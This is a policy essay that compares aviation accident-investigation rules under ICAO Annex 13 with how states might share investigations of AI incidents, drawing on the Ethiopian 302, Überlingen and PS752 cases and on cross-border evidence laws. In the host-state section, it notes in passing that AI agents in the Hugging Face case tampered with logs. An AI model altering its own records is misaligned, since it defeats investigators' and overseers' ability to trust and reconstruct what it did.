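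Investigators would also need to decide which parts are "major". Aviation regulators certify engines and propellers separately from the aircraft, which gives an official answer for those parts, but no authority certifies AI components this way. One workable test would be whether the supplier has evidence that nobody else can provide. The Israeli company might have a copy of the forged page as the agent saw it, which would justify inviting Israel. The Indian contractor's instructions are already in the Singaporean company's files, so India's participation would add little.

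### Designers who cannot control how people use their models

The South Korean developer in the open-weight example may know nothing about the Brazilian clinic or the dangerous dose. Aircraft manufacturers know which airlines have their aircraft, receive reports of faults and can send out warnings, but a developer that lets anyone download its weights usually has no list of users to warn. South Korea could explain how the developer trained the original model, but it would have no record of the incident.

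On the other hand, Brazil would need less help. Its investigators could download the original weights, obtain the retrained version from the clinic and test both with the same patient's details. If only the retrained model recommended the dangerous dose, the fault would more likely lie in the Indian company's work. Investigators cannot run this test on a model whose developer keeps the weights private, unless the developer lets them. Open weights therefore let the lead state gather more evidence itself, even though they give the designer less control over how the model is used.

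PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that when another company builds a developer's model into a product for the EU market, the developer normally keeps the legal duties for the model and the other company takes on those for the product. The developer can avoid its duties by explicitly excluding the EU market. Such an exclusion would be a bad reason to leave the developer's state out of an investigation, because the developer still knows just as much about its model, though it may be a fair way to allocate legal duties.

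### How few states would hold the design role

Few countries have companies that train the most capable models. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from institutions in the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. The count includes many models below the frontier, and development at the frontier is probably even more concentrated. American companies developed the models in all four incidents of 2026. Other companies rely on a few developers. Cursor, for example, built on Moonshot's model and, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), also depends on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with which it competes.

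Aircraft design is similarly concentrated. Boeing and Airbus design most of the world's large airliners, so the United States or France takes part in most investigations of major crashes, and their investigators have become very experienced. If AI followed the same pattern, American or Chinese officials would take part in nearly every serious investigation, and each government would need enough specialists to do so. If the State of Design also led the investigation, those two governments would run nearly all of them.

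### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The second Boeing 737 MAX crash is the clearest test of an investigation that the design state does not lead. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 and crashed about six minutes later, killing all 157 people on board. Soon after take-off, the left-side sensor that measures the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air began giving false readings. They reached 74.5 degrees, while the right-side sensor's readings stayed at or below 15.3 degrees. The false readings triggered flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

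The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) sets out who took part.

| State | Position under Annex 13 | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | States of Occurrence, Registry and the Operator; lead state | The investigation bureau, with the Ethiopian aviation regulator and Ethiopian Airlines as technical advisers |
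| United States | States of Design and Manufacture | The NTSB, with Boeing and the FAA as advisers |
| France | Admitted under paragraph 5.23 for reading the recorders | The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency |

The EU's aviation safety agency also had a representative, but only for the preliminary report. France took part because of its laboratory, not because of the engines, although these came from a joint venture between the American company GE and the French company Safran.

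Ethiopia chose to have the flight recorders read in France. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) attributes the choice to a wish to be independent of the American manufacturer. Ethiopian investigators recovered the recorders the day after the crash and accompanied them to the BEA's laboratory at Le Bourget. French specialists extracted the data under the direct supervision of Ethiopia's investigator-in-charge. The NTSB, Boeing and the FAA took part in reading the flight data recorder.

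Even in Paris, the investigators needed a Boeing technical document, which the NTSB supplied, to turn the recorder's raw data into speeds, angles and control movements. The investigation later used Boeing's engineering simulator as well. Ethiopia thus kept custody of the evidence while drawing on the manufacturer's knowledge to understand it.

Ethiopia published its final report on 23 December 2022, almost four years after the crash. The probable cause, as reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS because of the false sensor readings. When the report was released, the head of the investigation blamed Boeing for not disclosing problems with MCAS early enough, according to Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737-8 MAX* (2022).

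The Americans agreed that MCAS had played a central part but disagreed with Ethiopia about why the sensor failed. Ethiopia concluded that electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production had disabled the sensor's heater and led to the false readings. The NTSB (2023) concluded that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane. The NTSB had given Ethiopia evidence for this, but Ethiopia left it out of the report.

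The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, supported the bird-strike explanation. It cited wind tunnel tests, modelling and an analysis of how the vane broke, which the sensor's manufacturer carried out and presented in Addis Ababa in September 2019. The manufacturer had an obvious interest in the result, but the BEA's support makes the American position more credible because France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival.

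Both agencies also thought Ethiopia had said too little about the pilots. The BEA criticised the crew for not following the stall recovery procedure, repeatedly trying to engage the autopilot and leaving the engines at take-off thrust. The first officer had flown only about 300 hours and seemed overwhelmed. The BEA regretted that Ethiopia had cut parts of the cockpit transcript that showed his difficulties, and wanted a fuller analysis of the crew's training.

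Ethiopia and the United States also disagreed about what the pilots could have known. The NTSB called Ethiopia's finding about a lack of MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent information to every airline operating the aircraft four months before the crash. The BEA gave a consistent account but added that Ethiopian Airlines passed the information on only through Logipad, a system that did not let the airline confirm that pilots had read and understood it.

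Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* accepts that mistakes in the design and certification of Boeing's aircraft created the conditions for the crash, but criticises Ethiopia for not examining the pilots' performance. Reporting on both the mistakes and the pilots' performance could have led to more safety improvements than reporting on only one.

The NTSB received a first draft of Ethiopia's report in 2021 and sent comments, mostly on human factors. Ethiopia returned a revised draft, which the NTSB still found inadequate. The NTSB then sent longer comments and asked Ethiopia to append them if it would not adopt them. The BEA also asked for its comments to appear with the report. Paragraph 6.3 requires the lead state to either adopt such comments or append them.

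Ethiopia instead linked to an outdated version of the American comments, according to the NTSB (2022). The report's table of contents lists six pages for a response from Boeing and one for an attachment headed "NTSB, BEA". Ethiopia had also added material since the last draft without giving the NTSB a chance to review it.

On 27 December, the NTSB took what it called the "unusual step" of publishing its comments on its website. The BEA published its comments the following week, and the NTSB issued further comments in January 2023. So paragraph 6.3 did not get the dissenting states' objections into Ethiopia's report. The states could still publish them after its release, but anyone who reads only the report may miss them.

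### Whether the home state should lead

One argument for letting the developer's home state lead the investigation is that it has the engineers who trained the model, legal power over the company that employs them, and the best chance of getting the fault corrected for every user. Its claim is stronger than that of an aircraft's State of Design, because an AI developer often has the operating records too. The home state could also study the model once, so that each affected state would not have to repeat the work.

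The usual objection to letting the state of design or manufacture lead an investigation is that its government may protect an important industry or its own regulators. After the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, China and the European Union grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did. The FAA had certified the aircraft and delegated some of the work to Boeing's own staff. If the United States had led the investigation, its findings on certification would have faced suspicion of bias even if they were correct. A government that regards AI as vital to its economy and security could be more tempted to protect its industry or regulators.

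The United States has also scrutinised its own manufacturer and regulator, however. In September 2019, while Ethiopia was still investigating, the NTSB issued seven safety recommendations to the FAA arising from the two MAX crashes. Paragraph 6.8.1 lets participating states issue their own recommendations after coordinating with the lead state. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS. An investigation authority can criticise its own country's regulator, but this safeguard depends on the authority's independence.

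The lead state can have a conflict of interest too. Ethiopia's government owns Ethiopian Airlines, which was both the subject of the investigation and a technical adviser to it. The investigation bureau reported to the transport ministry. Blaming Boeing entirely suited Ethiopia, just as blaming a bird strike and pilot error suited the American manufacturer. Taking the lead away from a company's home state therefore does not remove bias, but it does give that state's government less power over the result.

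Supporters of Annex 13 can reply that the lead state does not need to be an expert, because advisers from the manufacturer supply expertise without control. This worked well in Paris, where Boeing helped explain the data while Ethiopia had custody of the recorders. The later dispute exposed a weakness, since a lead state that is free to ignore self-serving advice can also ignore good advice. Still, the NTSB and the BEA had seen enough evidence to challenge the findings in detail, which outsiders could not have done.

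The reply is weaker for AI systems that a developer runs itself. Ethiopia had the aircraft's recorders, so Boeing could not withhold them, but Australia did not have OpenAI's record of what the model did on the Medicare portal. In a similar investigation, an adviser from OpenAI would explain evidence that OpenAI had selected. The adviser system can supply expertise without giving the developer control only if someone other than the developer secures the records first.

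Paragraph 5.26 of Annex 13 requires accredited representatives and their advisers to give the lead state all the relevant information they have. But the State of Design need not bring in advisers from the manufacturer, and in an AI investigation, a government representative without the developer's logs would have little to share. An AI version of the rule would need to require the home state to get the developer's records and send people who can explain them.

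## Host state: the country where the computing takes place

In the example of the Kenyan nurse, the host state is Ireland, where the computers running the screening tool are located. One system can have several host states. If the cloud company runs the model in Ireland but stores its records of requests in Sweden, Sweden may matter more to an investigator.

None of the five roles in Annex 13 fits Ireland. It would be the State of Occurrence only if the place of computing counted as the place of the incident. It is not the State of Registry, because no register gives the tool Irish nationality. The cloud company owns the machines, but it did not train the model, assemble the product or decide to use it on job applicants, so its presence does not make Ireland the State of Design, the State of Manufacture or the State of the Operator.

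The nearest match is paragraph 5.15, which requires a state to pass on information if the aircraft used, or would normally have used, that state's facilities or services. For AI, this could even include a data centre that usually handled a customer's requests but had sent them elsewhere because it was full.

Paragraph 5.23 lets states take part if they provide help on request. A host state that volunteers its information fulfils its duty under 5.15 but does not gain the right to a representative under 5.23, because nobody asked for its help. Annex 13 also does not require the State of Occurrence to notify a state that only supplied a service. Air traffic controllers usually notice when an aircraft disappears, but a government may never learn that a data centre on its territory was involved in an AI incident.

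### A Swiss service that failed over Germany

The closest precedent in aviation is the Überlingen collision of 2002. A Tupolev Tu-154M flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided over Germany, in airspace that Swiss controllers in Zurich managed under an agreement between the German and Swiss air navigation services.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), describes what went wrong in Zurich. One controller, working alone, was handling both aircraft while also guiding a delayed Airbus from a second workstation on a different radio frequency. His colleague had gone to rest, which managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the computers that night, so the visual collision warning and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were off. A German controller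 in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich.

Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the warning systems on board advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed the warning system, so both aircraft descended and collided at 34,890 feet.

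| State | Connection with the accident | Part in the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Both aircraft crashed there | Lead state |
| Russia | Registry, operator, design and manufacture of the Tupolev | Accredited representative |
| Bahrain | Registry and operator of the Boeing | Accredited representative |
| United States | Design and manufacture of the Boeing | Accredited representative |
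| Switzerland | Supplied the air traffic control service | Accredited representative |

Switzerland therefore took part without holding any of the five roles, presumably because it had supplied information and experts. On the day after the collision, six German investigators went to the crash site and two flew to Zurich, where Germany had no legal power, to work with the Swiss accident investigation bureau. The Swiss bureau, which understood the equipment, examined the radar system, and the Germans included its results in their own report.

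Even so, some evidence was missing because the Zurich system recorded the raw radar data and the output of its main computer, but not the output of the backup computer that the controller was relying on. Four days after the collision, the Swiss bureau announced that the recordings did not accurately reflect the data available to him, Dawn reported at the time. The German report later recommended equipment that could reconstruct everything shown on a controller's screen.

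The BFU found two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the advice of their warning system. It also blamed contradictory international rules about such systems, and managers in Zurich who had let one controller work alone at night. It addressed ten of its 19 safety recommendations to the Swiss aviation regulator. The first three of these came in July 2003, ten months before the final report, and one called for at least two controllers on duty at all times.

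FlightGlobal reported that a Swiss prosecutor had charged eight employees of Skyguide, the air traffic control company, with manslaughter. A Swiss court convicted four of them in 2007. Germany led the safety investigation, while Switzerland, which had supplied the service, ran the enforcement inquiry.

A data centre is only partly comparable to the control centre in Zurich. Controllers in Zurich were instructing the pilots, whereas technicians in an Irish data centre keep the machines running and never see the nurse's application. Switzerland also had a specialist bureau that could examine a radar system, and few countries have a similar body for AI.

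The comparison with Switzerland fits better when the hosting itself fails. In the Hugging Face break-in, the state that hosted the hijacked test environment would be in much the same position, because a weakness in a service on its territory may have helped cause harm elsewhere.

### Where AI computing stands

Few countries host much of the computing behind advanced AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, largely from customs records, that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States. China has about 10%, including chips it makes itself, which leaves roughly 18% for all other countries. The American share is still growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same estimates, puts it at 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are less powerful models.

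Europe has less computing power than the size of its economy would suggest. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share of high-performance AI computing at less than 5% in 2025. All the major AI data centres that European countries had publicly reported appeared to have less computing power combined than one site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known site in operation.

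The largest sites are also mainly American. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China had three of the top 60. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) cites Oxford researchers' finding that only 32 countries host the data centres needed to develop advanced AI. More countries can host smaller models, which run on ordinary servers.

These figures suggest that the host state will often be the United States, and so will often also be the developer's home state. Where the two differ, an American company may still own the machines. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

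Finding the data center is harder than estimating a country's share of AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a public database, drawn from satellite images and permits, that covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI computing power in September 2026. An investigator could not tell from even a complete map which site had handled a particular request.

### What a host state can do

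A government can send officials into a building on its own territory, which no other government may do without its consent. The officials usually need a warrant or a regulator's power of inspection, and can then photograph the equipment, question staff and take machines away. Malaysian customs officers used this power over hardware on 15 October 2026, when they seized 30 AI servers worth about $12.1 million at Kuala Lumpur airport. Officials alleged that the shipment lacked the required authorisation, according to *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026). That was a customs case, and the servers were still in transit.

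Seizing a running server is a poor way to investigate an AI incident. Turning off the power erases its working memory, and the server may also be in use by unrelated customers. An order to preserve data is usually more useful because it stops the cloud company from deleting logs and stored files while investigators work out what they need.

The host state can then compel the cloud company to hand over information. The company's records can show who rented which machines, when they ran and which outside addresses they contacted. Investigators can rarely tell from these records why a model did something, but they can use them to check the developer's account of what it did. If OpenAI was renting the computers in the Medicare incident, the cloud company's connection logs might have provided a second record of when the agent reached the portal.

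A second record would be valuable because AI agents can tamper with the first, as some did in the Hugging Face case. Logs kept by another company on separate systems would normally be harder for them to alter.

A host state can also order a data centre to disconnect a system that is still doing harm. The order may stop the harm only briefly if the operator can restart the same system in another country within minutes.

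### What stays out of its reach

Encryption can stop officials from reading data even when they have the right machine. Many customers encrypt their stored data and keep the keys, so the cloud company can hand over only unreadable files. Some newer AI chips also keep data encrypted while the model processes it, so that the data centre's owner cannot read it. The host state then needs help from the customer, who may be abroad.

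The records may also be outside the host state. A developer can send its logs to a central store in another country as soon as the model produces them, leaving nothing useful on the machines that did the computing. Cloud companies also copy data between countries to protect it from fires and power cuts, so an Irish preservation order may protect the copy in Ireland without stopping anyone from changing another copy in Virginia.

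Foreign ownership causes a more ordinary difficulty, because the local subsidiary may employ electricians and security guards while the engineers who can retrieve a customer's data work at the parent company's headquarters. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, count the positions each country holds in the AI supply chain. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine, but only one involves operations on Swiss territory. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position through its own companies and four through operations on its territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of connection is enough to give a government control.

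A host state may not know who owns the chips. In December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the authorities lacked proper records on the country's chip customers. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he had asked the United States for the importers' names. A government without these records would struggle to decide whom to serve with a preservation order.

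### Laws that look past the building

Prosecutors faced these problems long before AI agents existed, and governments have responded with rules that depend less on where the data is. Four kinds of rule matter for a host state.

**The CLOUD Act.** In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court ruled in its favour in 2016. Congress settled the point in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires communications and cloud companies under American jurisdiction to produce data in their possession, custody or control, wherever they store it. American authorities can therefore demand data from an American cloud company's Irish data centre without asking Ireland. They still need a valid warrant or other legal order, and to get one for the contents of an account they usually need a criminal investigation.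 The Act does not require a company to decrypt data it cannot read.

The Act allows agreements under which foreign authorities can send orders directly to American companies in cases of serious crime. Britain has had one in force since 2022 and Australia since 2024. But the Act does not allow these orders to target Americans, including companies incorporated in the United States, so Australia's agreement probably would not have helped it obtain OpenAI's own records of the Medicare incident.

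**The EU's e-Evidence Regulation** has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark. It lets authorities in one member state order a company in another to produce or preserve electronic evidence. Salgado, Propp and Giacometti explain in *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (2026) that companies offering services in the EU must name an establishment or representative to receive the orders. Orrick notes in *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) that the storage location is not decisive and that penalties can reach 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

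According to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*, a company has ten days to produce the evidence, or eight hours in an emergency. A preservation order lasts up to 60 days and can be extended by 30.

Two limits would matter a great deal in an AI case. According to its full title, given in eucrim's *E-evidence Regulation and Directive Published*, the regulation applies only to criminal proceedings and the enforcement of prison sentences that follow from them, so a safety investigator could not use it. It also covers only data that the company has already stored when the order arrives, according to Bird & Bird. If an order came after a delay as long as the 84 days in the Medicare incident, the order could not recover any log that the company had deleted after 60 days.

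Governments were also slow to prepare. ComplexDiscovery (2026) reports that in March the European Commission sent formal notices to 22 member states that had not reported full adoption of the accompanying directive. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) describes significant gaps that remained in the Netherlands and many other countries when the regulation began to apply.

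**Data embassies.** Some host states have agreed to give up part of their power over a data centre. Estonia keeps backup copies of important government records in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement that makes the premises inviolable, much like those of an embassy, so Luxembourg's police may not search them without Estonia's consent. A 2018 Bahraini law is not limited to government records and lets foreign customers keep data in Bahrain under their own country's law. In 2025 Saudi Arabia consulted on a draft law that would offer foreign governments and companies several similar arrangements.

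If the host state cannot enter the building where an AI system ran or demand the records, a rule on AI investigations should make the state whose law governs the data responsible for preserving and supplying evidence. Otherwise, each government could say the other was responsible.

The United States controls the export of advanced AI chips and can attach conditions to licences for their use abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand face tighter restrictions. Malaysia responded that data centres in the country must comply with the US rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

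These controls govern who may use the chips, but a future licence could also require the buyer to keep activity logs and hand them over after an incident. This would help investigators in countries where local law is weak, although the US government might receive the logs before the host state or the country that suffered the harm.

| Rule | Effect on the host state's control | Use in a safety investigation | Status in late 2026 |
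|---|---|---|---|
| CLOUD Act | American authorities can bypass it | Little without a criminal case | In force; agreements with Britain and Australia |
| e-Evidence Regulation | Authorities in other member states can bypass it | None, as it covers only criminal proceedings | Applies since August, with gaps in national law |
| Data embassies | It gives up some or all access | Depends on the foreign state's consent | Agreement in Luxembourg, law in Bahrain |
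| Chip licence conditions | It shares control of the hardware with Washington | Possible if licences require logs | New rule since November |

### Whether hosting should earn a seat

There is a decent case for letting every host state take part in an investigation. Governments are more likely to help if they get something in return, and a host state may need the findings to protect other users of the same data centre. Its officials also know the local law and can reach the data centre's staff. For countries with no major AI developer, hosting might be the only way to gain experience investigating incidents.

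A model can end up running in a particular country simply because there was spare computing capacity there. If a cloud company moves a customer's requests from Ireland to Finland overnight because electricity is cheaper there, Finland learns nothing about the model and nobody in Finland is harmed. A full right to take part in the investigation would still give Finland access to all the relevant evidence, possibly including descriptions of security weaknesses that criminals could use. A long task might pass through five countries and add five governments to the investigation. Companies could also choose to run risky systems in a country whose government they expected to take their side.

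A duty to preserve and supply evidence is easier to justify, because it depends only on what the host state can reach. Paragraph 5.15 would need two changes to work for AI. It covers information the state already has, but most host states have nothing until they order a company to produce it, so the duty should extend to records the state can legally obtain. The host state should also have to preserve records as soon as it learns of the incident, since logs may be lost before the lead state has drafted a request.

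A host state that helps the investigation should be able to take a limited part in it, as under paragraph 5.23. If it supplied only connection logs, its representative would take part only in the work on those logs. A state that volunteered its evidence should qualify too, so that the lead state could not exclude it by not asking for help. If the data centre may have contributed to the incident, the host state should participate fully, because its companies and regulators may have to fix the fault. The lead state would have to judge this early, on incomplete evidence, and could admit the host state provisionally.

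When a host state supplies a cloud company's records as evidence, they may include other customers' confidential data. Paragraph 5.14.1 recommends that states agree on limits to disclosure and use before they exchange information. Under paragraph 5.14.2, a state that holds flight recorder data must give it to the lead state without delay and may not divulge it without the lead state's consent. A similar rule for AI logs would let a host state hand over a copy without making cloud customers' secrets public.

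None of this helps if the host state is unknown, as it still is for all four incidents of 2026. Usually only the developer, the deployer or their cloud company can say where a system was running, so one of them would have to include this in its first notification to the lead state, before the logs expire.

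## Affected states: what a country gets when it is harmed

A country may be harmed by an AI incident even if it has no developer, deployer or data centre connected with it, as Kenya is in the example of the rejected nurse. The closest provision in Annex 13 to Kenya's case is paragraph 5.27, which covers states whose citizens die or suffer serious injuries. It gives those states only expert status, which lets them visit the scene and receive publicly releasable information but not take part in the investigation.

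### How victims' states gained a place

The right first appears in the amendment table in ICAO's Annex under Amendment 5, which applied from August 1976 and concerned states with "fatalities to [their] citizens". Serious injuries first appear in the 1994 entry. ICAO changed the provision again in 2001 and 2010, and the 2010 change removed almost as much as it added. Latvia's legislation website, Likumi.lv, reproduces the 2001 wording, and the current wording dates from ICAO's *Annex 13* (2010).

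| | From 2001 | From 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing an expert | The state had to ask, and the lead state had to agree | The state has a right to appoint one |
| Facts | All relevant factual information | Only facts approved for public release, with news of progress |
| Identifying victims | The expert had a right to take part | The state may help |
| Survivors from the expert's country | The expert had a right to help question them | The state may help in meetings with them |
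| Final report | A copy | A copy |

The 2010 version grew out of a complaint at ICAO's assembly. ICAO's *Participation of States in Investigations* (2008) describes one state's concern that countries whose citizens had died could have great difficulty getting information for the families. That state wanted the countries of departure and arrival to have access to the ongoing investigation. ICAO's secretariat replied that larger teams tend to take longer and that more comments on a draft may delay the report. The secretariat instead proposed letting every state with citizens on board appoint an expert, whether or not any of those citizens were harmed.

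Several states thought even this would cost too much and slow investigations, according to ICAO's *(Draft) Report to Plenary on Agenda Item 1.2* (2008). The meeting kept the right for states whose citizens had been killed or seriously injured, because those states need to inform the families. It also agreed on a new recommendation that the lead state release established facts during the first year.

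Some governments have been slow to use the right. FlightGlobal reader Jack Emmerson complained in a letter after the Concorde investigation that Britain was reluctant to ask for expert status when Britons died abroad. He was campaigning for a change of policy, so his account may be one-sided.

### Why aviation can live with a weak right

Paragraph 5.27 is tolerable because the country where people are harmed normally leads the investigation. Most of the dead in a crash are on board or on the ground nearby, and the lead state usually has citizens among them. If ten foreign passengers die, their government has little evidence of its own to offer and can generally rely on the lead state to want the same answers.

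This reasoning fails when the state leading the investigation caused the crash. On 8 January 2020, Iran's armed forces shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. According to *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021), the dead included 55 Canadian citizens and 30 permanent residents of Canada. Iran led the investigation as State of Occurrence, while Canada's Transportation Safety Board (TSB) had only expert status.

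Iran refused to let Canada appoint an accredited representative, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Flight PS752*, and took more than six months to have the flight recorders read. Canada still got more than it was entitled to under paragraph 5.27. In Canadian parliamentary testimony published on openparliament.ca, the TSB said that two of its investigators spent six days in Tehran and that its specialists later attended the reading of the recorders in Paris. Kathy Fox, who chaired the TSB, told the same hearing that experts do not normally take part in reading the recorders, even as observers.

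Canada did not at first receive the draft report either. It gained access through Ukraine, which had a full right to participate. TSB's *Flight PS752 Safety Investigation* (2021) explains that Ukraine appointed the Canadian expert as a technical adviser to its accredited representative, and that advisers may help review the draft. Canada had repeatedly asked Iran what led to the missile launch and why the airspace stayed open during a military alert. When Iran published its final report in March 2021, Canada's government called it incomplete.

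### What Australia would get if the United States led

If the developer's home state led AI investigations, most affected states would be in a position like Canada's. The developer, and perhaps the regulator that should have supervised it, would be in the lead state, while the people harmed would be elsewhere. In the Medicare incident, Australia would have had the greatest stake in the outcome but no right to see OpenAI's records.

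Under the present wording, Australia would not qualify for expert status, because nobody died and ICAO defines a serious injury in physical terms, such as a broken bone or more than 48 hours in hospital. Broadening the definition to cover damage to computer systems would help only a little, because the right to send an expert to the scene would only give Australia access to its own web portal.

Paragraph 5.23 offers a better route. If the United States asked for the portal's logs and Australia supplied them, Australia could appoint an accredited representative. But the United States, as lead state, could limit the representative's role to the portal, or prevent the appointment by not asking for the logs.

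Affected states also have no right to prompt notice. Under paragraph 4.2, the first notification of a crash must include the nationalities of the passengers and crew if that information is readily available, but paragraph 4.1 does not require anyone to send the notification to those passengers' governments. This rarely matters after a crash, because crashes are soon in the news. An AI incident may stay hidden for months, so an affected state may be unable to use a right to take part in the investigation unless someone has a duty to tell it about the incident.

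Giving every affected state full participation has drawbacks. A state's officials may know nothing about the model, and access to all the evidence could expose security weaknesses or trade secrets. A government might also use what it learned to help its own AI companies. Advisers can supply the missing expertise. The other risks justify limits on what a representative may see and disclose. For example, a representative could study the record of an incident without receiving a copy of the model's weights.

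Shipping offers a possible middle position. An older IMO text on casualties at sea recommended that a flag state's inquiry let a representative of another state concerned question witnesses through the inquiry and view all relevant documents, though the authority holding the inquiry kept some discretion. A similar rule for AI would have let Australia put questions to OpenAI's engineers and read the agent's transcript, even with the United States leading the inquiry.

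### When a hundred states are affected

The states that met in 2008 worried about the number of nationalities on one aircraft. A failure in a widely used AI model could harm people in a hundred countries within a day, and a hundred representatives could not all usefully question the same engineer. An AI agreement would need some way to limit how many representatives take part in an investigation.

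A rule could admit an affected state to an investigation only if the harm there was severe. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to set such a threshold. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, sets it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion. DORA, the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms, uses lower figures and several measures, including more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and effects in at least two member states.

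Officials can apply figures like these consistently, but they may not have them until the investigation is well under way. California's threshold would exclude nearly everything that has happened so far. A fixed number also treats countries unequally, because 40 deaths would be a national disaster in Iceland but might not earn it a seat.

Admitting states by their share of the victims adjusts for the size of the incident but favours populous countries. If the recruitment tool wrongly rejected 1,000 nurses, 400 of them Filipino, 300 Indian and the rest from thirty other countries, a 20% threshold would admit the Philippines and India. Kenya, with perhaps ten victims, would have to rely on those two governments, which would have no duty to represent it. Investigators would also need a nearly complete list of victims before they could calculate any state's share.

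Harm to a government's own systems is easier to establish. The state knows that it owns the system and usually holds logs that the investigation needs. Australia would qualify immediately. But states own different things. If the same agent damaged a public hospital in Britain and a private one in the United States, only Britain would qualify, even if patients at both hospitals suffered equally.

Gomez and colleagues considered the affected sector as a criterion for international escalation and rejected it, because equally severe incidents deserve the same response in any sector. Their objection applies less to choosing which states join an investigation, because that choice depends partly on what evidence each state can bring.

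The last option is to let several states share one representative. Canada's arrangement with Ukraine shows this can work. Paragraph 5.24 allows a representative any number of advisers, and a note lets a state choose them from any source. Ten states with damaged hospitals could therefore appoint one representative and nine advisers. Emmerson's letter suggested something similar for crashes with victims of several nationalities.

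Sharing a seat has drawbacks. Advisers work under the representative's supervision, so a state that disagreed with the group might struggle to get its view into the report. Some states also distrust each other too much to share a seat.

| Basis for a seat | Medicare portal | Ten hospitals | 1,000 rejected nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Australia probably excluded | Depends on harm to patients | Probably no state |
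| Share of victims, at 20% | Australia | No state, with a tenth each | Philippines and India |
| Harm to state systems | Australia | States with public hospitals | No state |
| Shared representative | Not needed | All ten, through one seat | All 32, through one or a few seats |

No single threshold works well for all three cases. A workable rule might be to notify every affected state and give it the facts, then offer an individual seat to any state that suffered severe harm or damage to its own systems. The remaining states could share a few seats. The right to information would not depend on a threshold, because information is much easier to share than a place in the investigation.

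### Eight criteria for an international response

Governments need to decide which incidents call for an international response before they decide which states take part. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for this, selected from 27 candidates. Each incident is put in one of three classes: escalate (it needs international coordination), alert (other states should have information or support), or discard. When they tested the criteria on ten incidents, five came out as escalate, two as alert and three as discard.

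| Criterion | What it asks | What happened in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the incident? | AI's role was unconfirmed in an alleged ricin plot, which ended as discard |
| 2. Scope | Does existing law exclude this kind of use? | Reported Israeli use of AI in military targeting ended as discard |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI assist with weapons of mass destruction, did someone steal model weights, or did the developer lose control? | A Chinese-linked spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code escalated at once |
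| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? | Grouped sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, and cases of psychological harm to chatbot users |
| 5. Harm | Is the harm of a recognised type, and at level 4 or 5 of five? | Escalated both of those groups |
| 6. Spread | Does containment need several countries? | Helped escalate two Russian influence operations |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Also helped escalate the influence operations |
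| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a failure that could affect others? | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, produced an alert |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear, and less well for harms that build up. Grok's users were making about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak, but a single image would score only 2 or 3 for severity. Grouping the images under criterion 4 solved this in principle. According to the study, severity triggered the escalation of both the deepfakes and the psychological harm, yet neither reached level 4 in any one category on the measured scale. The result seems to have depended on the assessors' judgement of the combined harm.

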